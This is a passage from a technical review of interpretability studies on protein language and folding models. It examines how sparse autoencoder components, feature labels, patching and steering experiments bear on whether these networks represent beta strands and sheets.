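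Parsan and colleagues also checked whether ESMFold could still fold proteins from the reconstructed vectors. They gave its trunk only the last layer of ESM-2 and compared the predictions with experimental structures for 17 proteins from the CASP14 contest. The average backbone error was 2.9 Å with the original vectors, 3.2 Å with the reconstructed ones, and 15.1 Å with ESM-2's output removed. Between 8 and 32 active components per residue were enough for reasonable predictions. The sparse code therefore preserves the information from ESM-2 that ESMFold uses to build sheets, at least for these proteins. This information could be in one strand component, in hundreds of family detectors, or in components for something else from which the trunk infers the strands.

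The effect of dictionary size is harder to judge. On the same 8M model, Simon and Zou matched up to 143 concepts with 10,240 components, while Parsan and colleagues matched at most 95 with twice as many. The studies used different sparsity rules and slightly different lists of concepts, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a larger dictionary doesn't always match more labels. The argument about splitting suggests that it could even match fewer broad labels, as narrow components replace general ones. A study could test whether this happens to strands by varying only the number of components and scoring each autoencoder against DSSP.

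Chance also affects which components appear. Parsan and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and warn that their own results may depend on the starting weights and the sample of proteins. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer, but they varied the training settings and kept the one whose components best matched Swiss-Prot. Their numbered components therefore come from one autoencoder, chosen partly for its agreement with human labels. A strand component that appeared in every run would be better evidence about ESM-2 than one found in a single run.

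### Components for pairs of residues

The studies above all assign components to single residues. Finding a component for strand pairing requires the pair representation, where an autoencoder must process a vector for every pair of residues.

Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, studied Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Separate components for every pair would be expensive and hard to interpret, so they used one set of components per residue for both representations. They first summarised the pair representation with a form of singular value decomposition, which extracts the main patterns in how each residue relates to all the others. They joined this summary to the residue's vector from the sequence representation and encoded the result as a sparse list hᵢ. The decoder rebuilds the sequence vector from hᵢ, and the vector for each pair as

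ẑᵢⱼ = Rhᵢ + Chⱼ + b

where R and C are matrices and b is a constant vector.

Migliorini and colleagues matched the components to UniProt annotations. With ordinary residue-level recall, 29.1% of concepts had a component with an F1 of at least 0.5 in the middle of the trunk, and 24.0% at its end. For neurons in the last layer of a medium-sized ESM-2, the figure was 0.8%. Both the network and the method differ in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the pair representation. The components they illustrate respond to disulfide bonds (F1 0.79), membrane-spanning regions (0.58) and the active site of proteases such as the one from HIV (0.93), and they illustrate none for strands or sheets.

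The decoder's formula also prevents it from representing strand pairing. It adds a contribution from residue i to one from residue j, with no term that depends on the combination. Any linear readout of the rebuilt pair vectors therefore has the form rᵢ + cⱼ plus a constant. In the hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK, residue 3 faces residue 10, and 5 faces 8. If S(i, j) is the readout's score for a pair, the formula requires

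S(3, 10) + S(5, 8) = S(3, 8) + S(5, 10)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. The pairs on the left face each other and the pairs on the right do not. If both pairs on the left score above some threshold, at least one pair on the right must do so too. No linear readout of PairSAE's reconstruction can mark the facing pairs of a hairpin correctly, even if one on Boltz-2's original vectors can. A more complex readout could combine the components of the two residues, for example by multiplying them, but no single component would then stand for the pairing.

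Liu and colleagues gave each residue pair in ESMFold its own sparse code, which takes more computation. Their probes could distinguish parallel from antiparallel strands using this code, so it retains information that PairSAE's decoder cannot represent. But a probe can combine many components, so it can score well even if no single component represents paired strands. To support the third claim for sheets, a researcher would have to find a component of the pair code that is active on facing residues in many unrelated folds and inactive on other pairs at the same distance.

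## How the choice of labels shapes what is found

Suppose that one component of ESM-2 is active only on residues in the outer strands of a sheet, and on all of them. Neither Swiss-Prot nor DSSP's letters distinguish outer strands from inner ones. In sheets of three equal strands, every residue the component marked would be in a strand, and it would mark two thirds of all strand residues, which gives an F1 of 0.80. A researcher using either set of labels would report an excellent strand component. If the labels included "outer strand", the component would score 1.00 for that label, and the researcher would report an outer-strand component instead.

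The feature vocabulary is the list of labels that a researcher compares with a network's components. It can bias a result through the choice of database, the number of comparisons, the threshold for a match and the examples picked for inspection. Some designs also use the vocabulary in training the autoencoder.

### Which properties have labels

Labels cover some properties much better than others. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) uses a test set of 486 proteins. Swiss-Prot annotations cover 99 of them and mark only experimentally characterised regions, so most residues have no label. DSSP can label every residue as helix, strand or coil once a structure exists. The paper applies DSSP to AlphaFold structures for 393 of the proteins and to Boltz-1's own predictions for all 486. A strand component therefore has a fair chance of matching DSSP labels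 but a poor chance of matching Swiss-Prot ones, while a component for metal-binding sites can match only Swiss-Prot labels.

The mix of labels also matters. Lu, Bau and Jin labelled the components of RumiFold using 562 concepts that apply to single residues and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins, such as families and enzyme classes, so about 94% of the concepts were at the protein level. This may be part of the reason most of the labelled components detected a family or domain. It is probably not the whole reason, because the 562 residue-level concepts included secondary structure, so a component that detected beta strands in general could have been labelled as such.

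Researchers also group labels, and their choice of groups can change the summary results. The Boltz-1 paper counts disulfide bonds as "sequence chemistry", together with amino acid identity. Liu and colleagues, who compare sequence-related and geometric components in ESMFold, leave disulfide bonds out of both groups because a disulfide needs two cysteines in the sequence and a bond in space. They also leave out secondary structure, so their totals for geometry exclude every component the labeller put under "secondary structure", including any for strands.

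### Millions of comparisons

A search that compares 10,240 components with 400 labels makes about 4.1 million comparisons. If a comparison counts as a match when chance alone would produce it once in a thousand times (p = 0.001), about 4,100 pairs will match by chance. For a single component, the probability of at least one chance match is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

if the comparisons are independent. A third of the components would have a label even if none of them meant anything. With RumiFold's vocabulary and 16,384 components, there are about 152 million pairs.

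A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, each of the 4.1 million pairs would need a p-value below about 0.00000001. Another remedy is to repeat the test on new proteins, since only about four of 4,100 chance matches would pass a second time. Simon and Zou guard against chance matches in InterPLM this way, using a separate test set. Neither remedy helps when a component responds to something correlated with the label, such as valine in the case of strands, because that match will recur on any set of proteins.

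Thresholds differ so much between studies that "matches a concept" has no fixed meaning. Network dissection, the method for image classifiers, scores overlap on a different scale. If its score is J, the corresponding F1 is

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

The method's threshold of 0.04 is therefore equivalent to an F1 of 0.08, while InterPLM requires 0.5. Freiesleben points out that even the best units shown in the original paper reached only 0.30, an F1 of 0.46, so none of them would pass InterPLM's test under an ordinary residue-style F1. The matches were still better than chance, since alignment decreased when the researchers rotated the network's units into arbitrary mixtures. Passing a low threshold can show that a component is related to a concept, but not that the concept describes the component well.

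### Judging by the strongest responses

Thousands of components are too many to inspect by hand, so language models often write the descriptions. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual procedure for text models. A language model reads passages on which a component is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict the component's activity on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The procedure does not test how the component affects the network's output.

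Many versions show the labeller only the examples with the strongest responses. The imaginary detector for extended stretches could have an activity of 1.0 on paired strands and 0.6 on unpaired ones. Its ten strongest examples would all be paired, so the labeller would reasonably write "beta strand" without seeing the unpaired strands that could have corrected the label.

Human judges can also miss features that are unfamiliar to them. In image networks, researchers can generate a picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. For one unit that Freiesleben discusses, this produced shapes like cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on the starting point and settings. People look for familiar things in such pictures and may not recognise an unfamiliar texture that the unit also responds to.

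Setlur and colleagues took up to 500 of the proteins that activated each component most strongly and counted a residue as active only if it was in the top 20% of non-zero activities. Residues with weaker activity served as negative examples. If a component responded to all strands but most strongly to twisted ones, a classifier trained on these examples would learn to detect twist, making the component seem more specialised than it is. For the database labels, they sampled proteins from eleven levels of activity, which covers each component's range of activity more evenly.

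### Training the autoencoder on the labels

The labels have the most influence when they help create the components. *ProtSAE* describes an autoencoder for ESM-2 in which some components have an assigned concept, mostly from the Gene Ontology, the standard catalogue of protein functions. The rest are free. For each assigned concept, a linear probe is trained on annotated proteins, and its weights set the component's direction. The reconstruction loss can change only the component's scale and offset. If the probe gives the concept a probability above 0.5, the autoencoder raises the component's activity to at least the average of the free components, so that it contributes to reconstructing x.

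ProtSAE's assigned components score much like ordinary probes. Averaged over three sets of function labels, their AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.751 for linear probes on ESM-2's vectors and 0.565 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Training the same design on DSSP's labels would produce a strand component whether or not ESM-2 has one. It would also produce a component for "valine or tryptophan" if that label were supplied, because residue type is easy to decode from the vectors. Such a component may be useful for annotating proteins or steering the model, but as evidence about the network, it shows only that the concept can be decoded.

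Tests of variants of the design suggest that the human vocabulary matches ESM-2 only in part. In one variant, the reconstruction loss could also change the directions of the assigned components. Reconstruction improved slightly, but the AUROC dropped sharply, so the directions that best rebuild ESM-2's vectors are not the ones that best predict the labels. The autoencoder also used the assigned components less without the rule that raises their activity. The training also penalises violations of logical relations in the Gene Ontology, for example that one function is a special case of another. Removing this penalty made both prediction and reconstruction worse. The loss in reconstruction suggests that the hierarchy is related to how ESM-2 organises proteins.

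### Five vocabularies for the same components

Setlur and colleagues tested several vocabularies on one set of components, which makes the effect of the vocabulary unusually visible. The components come from autoencoders for ESM-2 8M. The database labels are from InterPro, which combines several catalogues of families and domains. A protein-level match requires only that the component be active somewhere in the right proteins, while a residue-level match requires it to be active in the labelled region. The other vocabularies are short sequence patterns, position along the chain (22 rules such as "the first ten residues") and the geometry of the backbone. For layer 4, the shares of components with a statistically significant match were:

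| Vocabulary | Components matched |
|---|---|
| InterPro, by protein | 56.8% |
| InterPro, by residue | 61.5% |
| Sequence patterns | 77.6% |
| Position along the chain | 79.2% |
| Backbone geometry | 92.8% |
| Any of the five | 93.5% |

A component can match labels from several vocabularies, because a domain in a given family has a typical shape, a typical sequence and often a typical position. Four fifths of ESM-2's components match a label for position, such as the middle third of a chain, but few people would say that they represent position. For the same reason, the InterPro row for proteins is not enough on its own to conclude that ESM-2 mostly learns families, and the last vocabulary is not enough to conclude that it mostly learns shapes.

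A match can also be statistically significant but weak. For geometry, Setlur and colleagues used PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the classifier's cut-off changes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of positive residues. Components are active on so few residues that the median score for shuffled data was 0.007. A match with a PR-AUC of 0.03 could therefore be highly significant but a very poor description.

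In layer 4, 82% of the geometric matches scored below 0.3. The other 18% make up

0.928 × 0.183 ≈ 17%

of all components, and those above 0.6 make up only about 6%. In layers 2 and 6, the share at 0.3 or better is about 4% and 8%. These are real findings, since 0.3 is some forty times the chance level. Setlur and colleagues concentrate on these stronger matches for the same reason, and report that they depend mainly on the backbone, with little help from amino acid composition.

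The test in the row for InterPro by protein is harder to pass, because a real label has to beat the score on shuffled data, which had a median F1 of about 0.5. That score is high because the method tries many thresholds and keeps the best. For example, if the threshold is so low that 90% of the sampled proteins count as active, a random label carried by 35% of them predicts activity with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.35, for an F1 of 0.50. The gap between 56.8% and 92.8% therefore reflects differences in the tests as well as in the vocabularies.

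The test for geometry may also be too easy to pass. Setlur and colleagues shuffled activity among the residues of each protein. Active residues often come in runs, as do residues with similar geometry, and shuffling breaks up the runs of activity. An unbroken run in an arbitrary place could match some geometric pattern better than scattered residues do. Retraining the classifiers on shuffled data for layer 4 removed only about 0.3% of the significant components, but this check has the same weakness. Sliding each component's whole pattern of activity along the chain would keep the runs intact.

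### Four components with one label

Four components in layer 4 have the same residue-level InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On the protein Q15120, they mark different parts of that domain. One is active on the first and last thirds of a helix-rich region, and another on its middle third. A third marks the stretches that connect this region to a second helical region, and the fourth marks that second region. In about 81% of comparisons on shared proteins, two of these components had no active residues in common. Geometry predicted the activity of all four well, with a PR-AUC above 0.65.

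A researcher using only the InterPro label would count four copies of one feature. The geometric vocabulary distinguishes the four, which shows that the domain label was too coarse. This is a clear example of feature splitting, though nobody knows whether ESM-2 makes these divisions or the autoencoder introduced them.

Setlur and colleagues also report that geometry could distinguish 78% of the components in layer 4 that share a residue-level label. They called two components distinguishable if their classifiers relied on different descriptors, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 between the two lists of importances. However, many of the 44 descriptors measure nearly the same thing. For example, average curvature and the tendency of the chain to keep its direction both indicate how straight it is. Two classifiers for the same component could therefore rely on different descriptors by chance.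 A useful control would be to train two classifiers for the same component on separate samples and count how often their similarity falls below 0.5.

One component, 8518, bears directly on sheets. In the protein P37016, it is active on a region rich in beta structure with a strong twist. It is narrow, being active in only six of 50,000 families of metagenomic proteins, which researchers know from DNA collected in the environment. A classifier trained on Swiss-Prot proteins predicted its activity in these six families with an average PR-AUC of 0.73. In the example Setlur and colleagues illustrate, the component marks two beta-rich regions joined by a turn. None of the 44 descriptors is called "strand" or "sheet", so the match didn't depend on the textbook category, although people used that category afterwards to describe what they saw.

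The structures behind these descriptors come from AlphaFold, so the comparison may be circular. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learn from patterns in related sequences. If both made the same mistake about a protein, a component could match the mistaken geometry and look correct. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this problem and repeated the analysis on experimental structures for seven proteins. No PR-AUC changed by more than about 0.03. But in five of the seven, the predicted and experimental backbones differed by less than 0.5 Å, so there was almost no difference for the test to detect. In the most informative case, the backbones differed by 5 Å, and the PR-AUC was 0.30 with the AlphaFold structure and 0.28 with the crystal structure. That is one weak match on twelve active residues, which isn't enough to settle the question. Proteins for which AlphaFold is confidently wrong would be a better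 test.

### Labels written by a language model

Liu and colleagues used a language model to label 8,567 components of ESMFold's trunk, 5,595 from the sequence representation and 2,972 from the pair representation. For each component of the sequence representation, the prompt listed the ten residues with the strongest activity, along with their type, secondary structure, exposure to water, contacts and any UniProt annotation. The model had to write a short label and choose a category from a fixed list, which included secondary structure, burial, contact, functional site, chemical, positional and "other". For each component of the pair representation, the prompt contained five example pairs and a summary of distances, separation along the chain and secondary structure. The question was more open and included the instruction "Do not assume it is geometric."

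By these labels, 91% of the pair components and 57% of the sequence components are geometric. These percentages exclude the categories that Liu and colleagues considered ambiguous (2,097 sequence components and 350 pair components). Counting them all as geometric would raise the sequence figure to 73%, and counting them all as non-geometric would lower it to 36%. The pair figure would range from 80% to 92%. The pair representation is more geometric in every case, but the sequence figure depends heavily on how secondary structure is classified.

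The wording of the question also affects the labels. Liu and colleagues swapped the two questions while keeping the evidence for each component the same. After the swap, 99% of the pair components were labelled geometric, and the share of sequence components labelled geometric fell from 57% to 32%. They argue that this rules out the prompt as the cause of the difference, because a question about spatial relations moved the sequence components away from geometry. The result supports the contrast between the representations but gives less confidence in individual labels, since many sequence components must have changed category when only the question changed.

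The exchange also doesn't test how the kind of evidence given to the labeller affects the labels. The summary for a pair component gives its median distance, its range along the chain, how often both residues are buried and their usual secondary structure. A labeller given mostly geometric facts will tend to write geometric labels. A researcher could test for this by giving the model equally detailed facts of another kind, such as how strongly the two positions vary together in evolution, and seeing whether the labels change.

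One check gives the labels limited support. Liu and colleagues calculated how often each component's strongest residues were of a single type. This frequency predicted whether the language model had labeled the component an amino acid detector, with an AUROC of 0.85. They say the frequency was withheld from the prompt, but the prompt listed the type of each example residue. The result therefore shows mainly that the language model read its examples correctly.

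In a more demanding check, Liu and colleagues grouped the pair components by label and trained a probe on each group to predict relations computed from coordinates. In block 24, the components labelled as sheet or strand predicted strand pairing with an AUROC of 0.938 and contacts within a helix with 0.839. The components labelled as helix scored 0.737 on strand pairing and 0.989 on helix contacts. A random group of the same size scored about 0.67 on both. The labels therefore carry information about sheets. The contrast is weaker in the last block, where the sheet group scored 0.932 on strand pairing and 0.900 on helix contacts. Because each probe combined a whole group of components, the test can't show that any one of them represents strand pairing.

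### When biochemistry rejects a link

Liu and colleagues also estimated which components drive which others. They used integrated gradients, a method that raises the components of an earlier block from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on a later component. They found that known biochemistry supported about 73% of the strongest links. The share was 79% for links within one representation, 75% for links from sequence to pair, and 63% for links from pair to sequence.

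"Known biochemistry" here means a set of rules that a program applied to the labels. Each amino acid has a list of keywords. Valine's includes "sheet", "strand" and "core", so a link between a valine component and one labelled "strand pairing" passes. For structural components, the rules specify which of four kinds of pair geometry each category may connect to: long-range contact, sheet pairing, helix packing or local turn. The category "contact" may connect to all four, so a link from it to a pair component of any of these kinds can't fail. Secondary structure may connect to three, burial and functional sites to two each, and disulfide bonds to one. If components were spread evenly over these categories and kinds, the rules would support

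(4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 20 = 60%

of links chosen at random. The real distribution is uneven, and links that involve amino acids follow the keyword lists instead, so this is only a rough guide. It does suggest that 63% could be close to chance. Liu and colleagues give no baseline of this kind. They could obtain one by shuffling the labels among the components and applying the same rules again.

A link may be rejected because the network has learned something false, because the method has misdescribed the link, or because the vocabulary has no entry for a valid relation. For example, the program rejected a link from "helix termini and tight turns" to a long-range contact because the rules include no relation between local shapes and distant contacts. Yet a tight turn lets a chain double back, as in the hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK, where the turn at N and G brings the two ends together. Liu and colleagues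 accept that such rejections reflect the limits of the rules.

The program also rejects a link from contacts within a helix to a valine component, on the grounds that valine disfavours helices. But it checks only the labels, not whether the link raises or lowers the valine component's activity. If helix contacts lowered that activity, the link would agree with the biochemistry used to reject it. The label "valine" might also be incomplete, since it rests on ten examples.

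To show that the network itself is wrong, a researcher would need to find proteins that ESMFold folds badly because of the link, and check that removing the link improves the prediction. Keywords aren't enough to show this. They also aren't enough to confirm the links that passed, because a link can join two plausible labels and still be unrelated to the reason biochemists connect them.

A rejected link may also reflect a real regularity that biochemists have not described. A vocabulary of known relations would classify it as an error.

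### Components that match nothing

In RumiFold, 86% of components had no label. In layer 4 of ESM-2 8M, only 6.5% of components had no significant match in any of the five vocabularies, but most of the others had weak matches. It is not yet known what the unlabeled components do, and several approaches start without biological labels.

A simple one compares residues with each other. Subtract the protein's average vector from each residue's vector, scale the results to length one, and compute

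Sᵢⱼ = x̂ᵢ · x̂ⱼ

for every pair of residues. The resulting table is a Gram matrix. If a language model had a single on/off direction for strands, the table would show a block of high values wherever the row and the column both fell in strands, even if the strands were far apart. Long helices look different in ESMC. They produce diagonal stripes, because residues seven places apart have similar vectors. A helix makes a full turn every 3.6 residues, so seven places is almost exactly two turns, and residues that far apart face the same way.

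This pattern requires at least two directions. If the vector of residue i contains the pair (cos 2πi/7, sin 2πi/7), its similarity to residue j is cos(2π(i − j)/7), which peaks at every seventh residue. An autoencoder whose components can't be negative would need several of them to cover the cycle, and none would match "helix" well because each would be active on only some of the helix's residues. Something similar could happen with strands, whose side chains alternate between two sides. A component for one side would cover half of the strand residues, so its F1 for "strand" could not exceed 0.67.

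The stripes could also come from repeats in the input sequence. For example, helices that wind around each other have oily residues in a pattern that repeats every seven positions. Even a model that had learned nothing would show a stripe in any protein with two identical domains if it gave each six-residue stretch its own random vector.

Another approach sorts components by what activates them. The workshop paper *bish-bash-fold* trained autoencoders on the final stage of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, a diffusion module that starts from random coordinates and removes the noise in steps. It then removed parts of the input. Some components were active only with a good alignment of related sequences, and others only without one. Others depended on the protein's own sequence, and a last group seemed to reflect what the model had learned about proteins in general. This scheme can classify components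 that biologists have not named. It doesn't show what they represent, though it could add detail to a known label. For example, a sheet component in the last group might reflect a tendency to build sheets regardless of the evidence.

The components may also be useful without names. In the same study, linear probes on them were more accurate than pLDDT at predicting whether designed proteins would succeed in the laboratory, for example whether they would be soluble.

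Research on image classifiers gives a reason to expect useful features that people have not defined. Freiesleben discusses work by Ilyas and others (2019), who concluded that these classifiers learn some features that people use and others that people do not. The unfamiliar features, such as the typical texture of sweaters, also predict the right class in new images, so they are not just accidents of the training images. Freiesleben speculates that, if prediction is the only goal, the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

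*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that predictive success doesn't make such a feature a discovery. Some inscrutable features may be real properties that only an "alien" form of perception can pick up. Others may be artefacts, like a lens flare in a photograph, which can help to predict where the sun was but isn't an object in the scene. In a folding network, an artefact might be a feature that tracks where crystallographers tend to cut a protein before they crystallise it. It would help to predict structures in the Protein Data Bank but provide no information about how proteins fold. Buckner thinks machine learning needs a systematic theory of artefacts to tell the two kinds apart.

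Many unnamed components may come from the autoencoder rather than the network. Figures from Setlur and colleagues make this plausible. ESM-2 8M's vectors have 320 entries, and their autoencoders use an average of 335 components per residue in layer 2, 252 in layer 4 and 727 in layer 6. Since 320 independent directions are enough to rebuild any such vector exactly, many different sets of 727 components might work equally well. It would therefore be unwise to look for a biological meaning in each component.

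The same doubt applies to named components, because they come from the same autoencoders. A match with "strand" is some evidence that a component reflects the protein, but a researcher who treats matched components as findings and the rest as noise has assumed that the network uses the human vocabulary. Researchers could judge both kinds by the same standard using tests that don't depend on labels, such as whether a component reappears when the autoencoder starts from different random weights, or whether removing it changes the predicted structure.

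## Whether the network uses sheets: patching, steering and ablation

The fourth claim is that the network uses a component for sheets when it predicts a protein's structure. Probes and labels can't establish this, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. To test the claim, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the prediction changes.

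A researcher can replace part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input (activation patching), add a chosen direction to the activations (steering), or remove a component or block a pathway (ablation). Lu and colleagues did all of these with beta hairpins in ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, and their experiments are the main evidence on the fourth claim.

### Moving a hairpin into another protein

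Suppose one protein, the donor, contains the hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK, and another, the target, has two helices joined by a short turn. A researcher runs both through ESMFold and saves the donor's internal state. She then runs the target again, but at one block of the trunk she replaces the vectors for the two helices with the donor's vectors for the hairpin, aligned at the loops. If the output has a hairpin where the helices used to be, the donor's vectors contained enough information to produce one.

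Patching also shows that the network can use this information, because the activations are read by the network's later blocks rather than by a probe that learns its own way of reading them.

Lu and colleagues chose 200 target proteins, 100 made of helices and 100 with hairpins, and took donors from about 130,000 regions of structures in the Protein Data Bank. They tried ten donors for each suitable region of a target and replaced 15 to 20 residues at a time. This gave about 10,000 swaps, some replacing helices with a hairpin and others replacing a hairpin with helices.

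Overwriting both representations in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40% of cases. One might expect a higher rate, since the patch includes the pair representation after the last block, which the structure module turns into coordinates. One likely reason for the failures is that the patch covers only residue pairs within the region, so the pairs linking the region to the rest of the protein still describe the target. When the patch also took those linking pairs from the donor, single-block patches worked until much later in the trunk. Conflict with the rest of the protein therefore seems to prevent some hairpins from forming.

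Patching ESM-2 or the structure module rarely produced a hairpin. Replacing amino acids in the target's sequence with the donor's also worked less often than patching the trunk. Lu and colleagues conclude that the trunk's representations contain information beyond the raw sequence. Some of that information probably comes from the rest of the donor protein, because the network computed the donor's vectors from the donor's whole sequence. When only the amino acids are swapped, the network processes them with the rest of the target's sequence instead.

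### Early in the sequence, late in the pairs

To find out when each representation matters, Lu and colleagues took the roughly 4,000 cases in which patching everything had worked and patched only one representation at one block. In ESMFold, patches to the sequence representation succeeded in about 40% of these cases at block 0 and became much less effective after block 7. Patches to the pair representation began to work around block 25, and their success rate peaked at about 22% near block 35.

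These percentages apply to cases that had already passed one test. If none of the excluded cases would have worked, the success rates over all 10,000 swaps would be

- 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% for the sequence representation
- 0.40 × 0.22 ≈ 9% for the pair representation

The selection makes sense for comparing blocks, since a swap that fails even when everything is patched is little use for studying timing. Because of it, though, the 40% at block 0 is not the chance that an arbitrary hairpin will transfer.

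Sequence patches work at early blocks, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of patches to ESM-2. The trunk's starting vectors come mostly from ESM-2's last layer, so patching that layer should be similar to patching the sequence representation at block 0. Lu and colleagues conclude from the failure that ESM-2's representations alone don't determine secondary structure. The results at block 0 suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for the cases that transferred.

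OpenFold shows the same pattern as ESMFold. In Boltz-1, sequence patches also work early in the trunk, but pair patches work across nearly all of it. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the sequence and pair representations are connected. In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence representation still describes the target's helices after an early pair patch, and it soon overwrites the patch. In Boltz-1's trunk, the sequence representation doesn't update the pair representation, so the patch isn't overwritten.

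If this explanation is right, ESMFold's pair representation could contain a hairpin well before block 25, at a stage when a patch would not last. We therefore can't infer from the late window when the hairpin first appears there.

### From the sequence to the pairs

Information about the hairpin has to move from the sequence representation to the pair representation at some point. Lu and colleagues followed it in 400 cases where a sequence patch at block 0 had succeeded. At each block, they measured how far the pair representation had moved from the target's normal state towards the donor's:

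α = ⟨z(patched) − z(target), z(donor) − z(target)⟩ / ‖z(donor) − z(target)‖²

α is 0 if the pair representation is the same as in an ordinary run of the target, and 1 if it matches the donor's. α ignores movement perpendicular to the line from target to donor. If the target is at (0, 0), the donor at (2, 0) and the patched state at (1.5, 1), then α is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and changing the patched state's second coordinate would not affect it.

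After the patch, the pair representation became much more like the donor's within about ten blocks, then changed slowly. This shift did not happen when Lu and colleagues blocked seq2pair, the pathway from sequence to pairs, during blocks 0 to 10. They also removed the pathway for 15 blocks at a time. Hairpin formation fell to nearly zero when the removal began anywhere from the start of the trunk to about the seventh block. When it began after block 12, hairpins formed as often as they did with the pathway intact. In Boltz-1 the corresponding point was block 4, which fits with its pathway being at the front of the network.

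The experiment is good evidence about timing, but it isn't specific to hairpins. With recycling off, seq2pair is the only way for information about a particular protein to enter ESMFold's pair representation, so blocking it early should damage any shape that depends on that representation.

The return pathway, pair2seq, carries contact information and affects later blocks, but hairpin formation mostly doesn't depend on it. In ESMFold's late blocks, the bias that pair2seq adds to the attention scores separates residues in contact from the rest with an AUROC close to 1. In the earlier workshop paper, Lu and colleagues patched the pair representation at block 27, and attention to contacts found only in the donor rose by up to 400%. Yet removing the bias after the patch caused only a minor drop in hairpin formation. The structure module also receives the pair representation directly, so it doesn't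 need this pathway.

### Steering with charge

A sequence patch of 15 to 20 residues replaces 15,360 to 20,480 numbers, and a pair patch replaces 28,800 to 51,200. Any of these numbers might be responsible for the hairpin. Steering changes the activations along a single direction, so it can test a more specific idea.

Lu and colleagues began with charge, because oppositely charged residues on facing strands often help to hold a hairpin together. They used the charge direction v described earlier, which points towards positive charge. In a target with two neighbouring helices, they changed the vector of each residue i to

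- sᵢ + αv in one helix
- sᵢ − αv in the other

with α equal to three standard deviations of the residues' positions along v. They ran about 500 cases per network, steering 15 blocks at a time. Hairpins appeared in the place of helices in all three networks, mainly when the steering took place in the early blocks.

They also gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge, which pushed the strands about 10 Å further apart. Opposite charges on helical targets brought the two sides closer together. In proteins of up to 40 residues, the effect began at about 0.4 standard deviations, grew steadily with the strength of the steering, and then levelled off. These results would be expected if the network had learned that like charges repel and opposite charges attract.

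However, Lu and colleagues tested like charges only on hairpins and opposite charges only on helices. A disturbance that broke up hairpins would also move their strands apart, even if it had nothing to do with charge. A fuller test would apply both kinds of steering to both hairpins and helices. If charge is responsible, equally strong steering with opposite charges should leave a hairpin's strands together. Steering along random directions at the same strength would also help.

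Two positive strands move apart, and so do two negative strands. This is harder to explain by general damage or by some other difference between the residues, such as size, because the effect depends on whether the two strands' signs match. The product in seq2pair can detect this.

Even if the effect is entirely due to charge, it shows only that a strong charge pattern can produce a hairpin, not that the network normally relies on charge to predict one. Only three of the twelve residues in SWTWENGKWTWK are charged, one glutamate and two lysines, and most of the others are tryptophan or threonine, whereas the experiment pushes every residue in one helix towards positive and every residue in the other towards negative. To find out how much the network's predictions of real hairpins depend on charge, a researcher could remove the charge direction from the residues' vectors and count how many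 hairpins the network still predicts. Freiesleben's second condition requires this kind of removal.

### Steering with distance

For the pair representation, Lu and colleagues used the linear distance probes described earlier. Each probe has the same weights w for every pair, so moving a pair's vector against w lowers the predicted distance. They chose the pairs of residues that would face each other if the two helices were a hairpin, and changed each one's vector to

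z′ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − αŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length one. They made the same change to zⱼᵢ and steered ten blocks at a time. The two sides moved together and hairpins formed in all three networks, most often with steering in the middle to late blocks. In the workshop paper on ESMFold alone, Lu and colleagues report that the formation of hydrogen bonds peaked at about 40%, for steering between blocks 20 and 35.

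Lu and colleagues describe the steering as moving pairs towards 5.5 Å, the usual distance between facing residues in an antiparallel sheet. But 5.5 Å doesn't appear in the formula. Every chosen pair gets the same push, wherever it starts, and the push is very large. They set α to 20 standard deviations of the pair vectors along ŵ. Suppose that the probe's predicted distances have a standard deviation of 10 Å. The push then lowers each prediction by

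20 × 10 = 200 Å

which would give most pairs a negative distance. The trunk had never received anything like this during training, and the later blocks and the structure module turned it into an ordinary hairpin.

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that the structure module uses the pair representation as a map of distances. In 600 proteins, Lu and colleagues multiplied the whole representation by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module. Larger factors expanded the predicted structure and smaller ones contracted it. Over the full range, the average distance between residues changed by about 15 Å in ESMFold, 20 Å in OpenFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1. Scaling the sequence representation had almost no effect on this average. It might still affect the local shape of the chain, since local changes would barely change an average over all pairs.

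### Distances, or a hairpin feature as well?

The steering experiments show that these networks respond in physically sensible ways to changes in charge and distance. This supports part of the fourth claim for those two properties, but not for hairpins, because nobody in these experiments identified a hairpin component and then changed it.

One explanation of the distance result is that no such component exists. The researcher specifies which pairs are close, and the network finds coordinates that fit. The earlier imaginary network, which stores only a table of distances, would also produce a hairpin if the researcher set the right entries, although nothing in it represents a hairpin.

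Alternatively, the close pairs may activate a hairpin component, which then shapes the rest of the structure. The steering changed only the distances between the two sides. It didn't directly straighten the backbone within each side or form hydrogen bonds, so something else had to turn the helices into strands.

This is some evidence that the network has learned what usually accompanies such a pattern of distances, but it wouldn't need a separate hairpin component to do so. Two extended stretches can lie side by side with every facing pair 5.5 Å apart, but two helices can't, because each backbone winds around its own axis and keeps turning away from the other. The triangle updates and the structure module were trained on hundreds of thousands of real structures, so they could produce extended stretches here from the general relations among distances.

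Patching can't distinguish these explanations either, because the donor's pair vectors contain the hairpin's distances along with anything else the network has computed about it. A useful test would be to find a direction that separates hairpin pairs from other pairs at the same distances, then steer along it without changing the probe's distance estimate. If hairpins still formed, distance alone couldn't explain them.

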